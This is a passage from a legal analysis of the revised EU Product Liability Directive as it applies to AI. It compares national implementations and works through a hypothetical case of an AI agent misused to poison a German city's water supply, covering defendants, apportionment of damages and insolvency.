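| Finland | No development-risk defence; the draft makes the presumption for complex cases easier to use |
| Sweden | The proposal also makes that presumption easier to use |
| Germany | Keeps the defence, except for genetic engineering; courts can order third parties to disclose evidence |
| Hungary | Limits the defence for medicines |
| Denmark | The draft keeps a separate rule that makes distributors prove they were not at fault |

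Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows the Finnish and Swedish wording on complex cases, and courts may have to decide. The German rule on third parties could help in AI cases, because a cloud provider may hold records that the developer lacks. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that an independent expert can examine trade secrets, such as source code or training data, while only the other side's lawyers see the result.

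Britain is no longer bound by EU law but may adopt a similar rule. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI, and expects to report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### An attack on a water supply

Suppose that in 2028 a criminal uses an AI agent to break into the controls of a German city's waterworks. The agent runs on a model released in Germany in 2027. Contaminated water makes 4,000 people seriously ill. Their losses average €50,000 each and total €200 million. Local businesses lose another €300 million while the water is off, and the criminal has no money to compensate anyone.

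The residents could sue three companies.

| Defendant | Alleged defect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | Contaminated water | It may not have €200 million |
| Maker of the control software | A security flaw | Software sold before 9 December 2026 falls under the old rules |
| AI developer | Weak safeguards against attacks | Showing that the public was entitled to expect better |

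The claim against the water company is the easiest, because the directive counts water as a product and contaminated water is plainly defective. The claim against the AI developer is harder, because the agent did what its user wanted and so didn't obviously malfunction. The preamble also links foreseeable use to lawful behaviour and to misuse that is "not unreasonable". A court could decide that a product's usefulness to a criminal doesn't make it defective.

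The residents would reply that the public is entitled to expect a widely available agent to resist an attempt to poison a city. Their case would be much stronger if the criminal had used a known trick that competitors already blocked. The court could order the developer to produce its logs and test results, and might apply the easier standard of proof if the model's workings were too complex to explain. The residents would still need to show that the poisoning probably would not have happened without the agent.

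If they succeeded, the criminal's role would not reduce what the developer owed. In an American state that divides liability by fault, a developer that a jury found 15% to blame would owe €30 million. Under the new product directive it would owe the full €200 million, although it could seek contributions from the other two companies. The directive would not cover the businesses' €300 million in losses. To recover them, the businesses would have to prove fault under ordinary German law, and the withdrawn directive might have helped them do that.

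Small changes to the facts would defeat or reduce the claim against the developer. If the criminal had stolen the model before its release, the developer could argue that it had never put the model on the market. If he had downloaded it from a non-commercial project, the open-source exception would apply. A hobbyist who had removed the safeguards and shared the result for free would not be liable under the directive either.

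If the model had been released in November 2026, Germany's 1989 act would apply. It caps a manufacturer's liability for injuries from one defect at €85 million, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software that customers use online. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification after the deadline can bring an older product under the new rules. Developers often update hosted models, so many will probably come under the new rules quickly, but a downloaded copy that nobody changes would stay under the old ones.

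Thousands of claimants would probably sue together. Every EU country must now have a procedure for collective consumer claims, according to the Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If the attack had also hit a Finnish city, its residents would normally sue under Finnish law, and the developer could not use the development-risk defence against them.

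### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose the attack did €30 billion of harm and the developer had €10 billion. The directive forbids caps, so the victims could claim the full €30 billion, but it does not require the developer to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital. It improves the victims' chances of full compensation mainly by giving them more companies to sue. A water company could not cover the remaining €20 billion, though, and an American developer's authorised representative might be a small firm with hardly any assets. Tran argues that cross-border AI disasters could exceed what any single state can compensate, and the directive creates no common European fund.

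The new Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims whose defendants are insolvent, "preferably not funded by public revenue". A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament has asked the government, in a non-binding resolution, to consider compulsory insurance for authorised representatives and a privately funded compensation fund.

The AI Liability Directive would have required the Commission to review the need for strict liability and insurance about seven years after the directive became law. The Commission dropped that requirement when it withdrew the proposal. It must still evaluate the product directive by December 2030, and its report must cover whether companies can buy product liability insurance.
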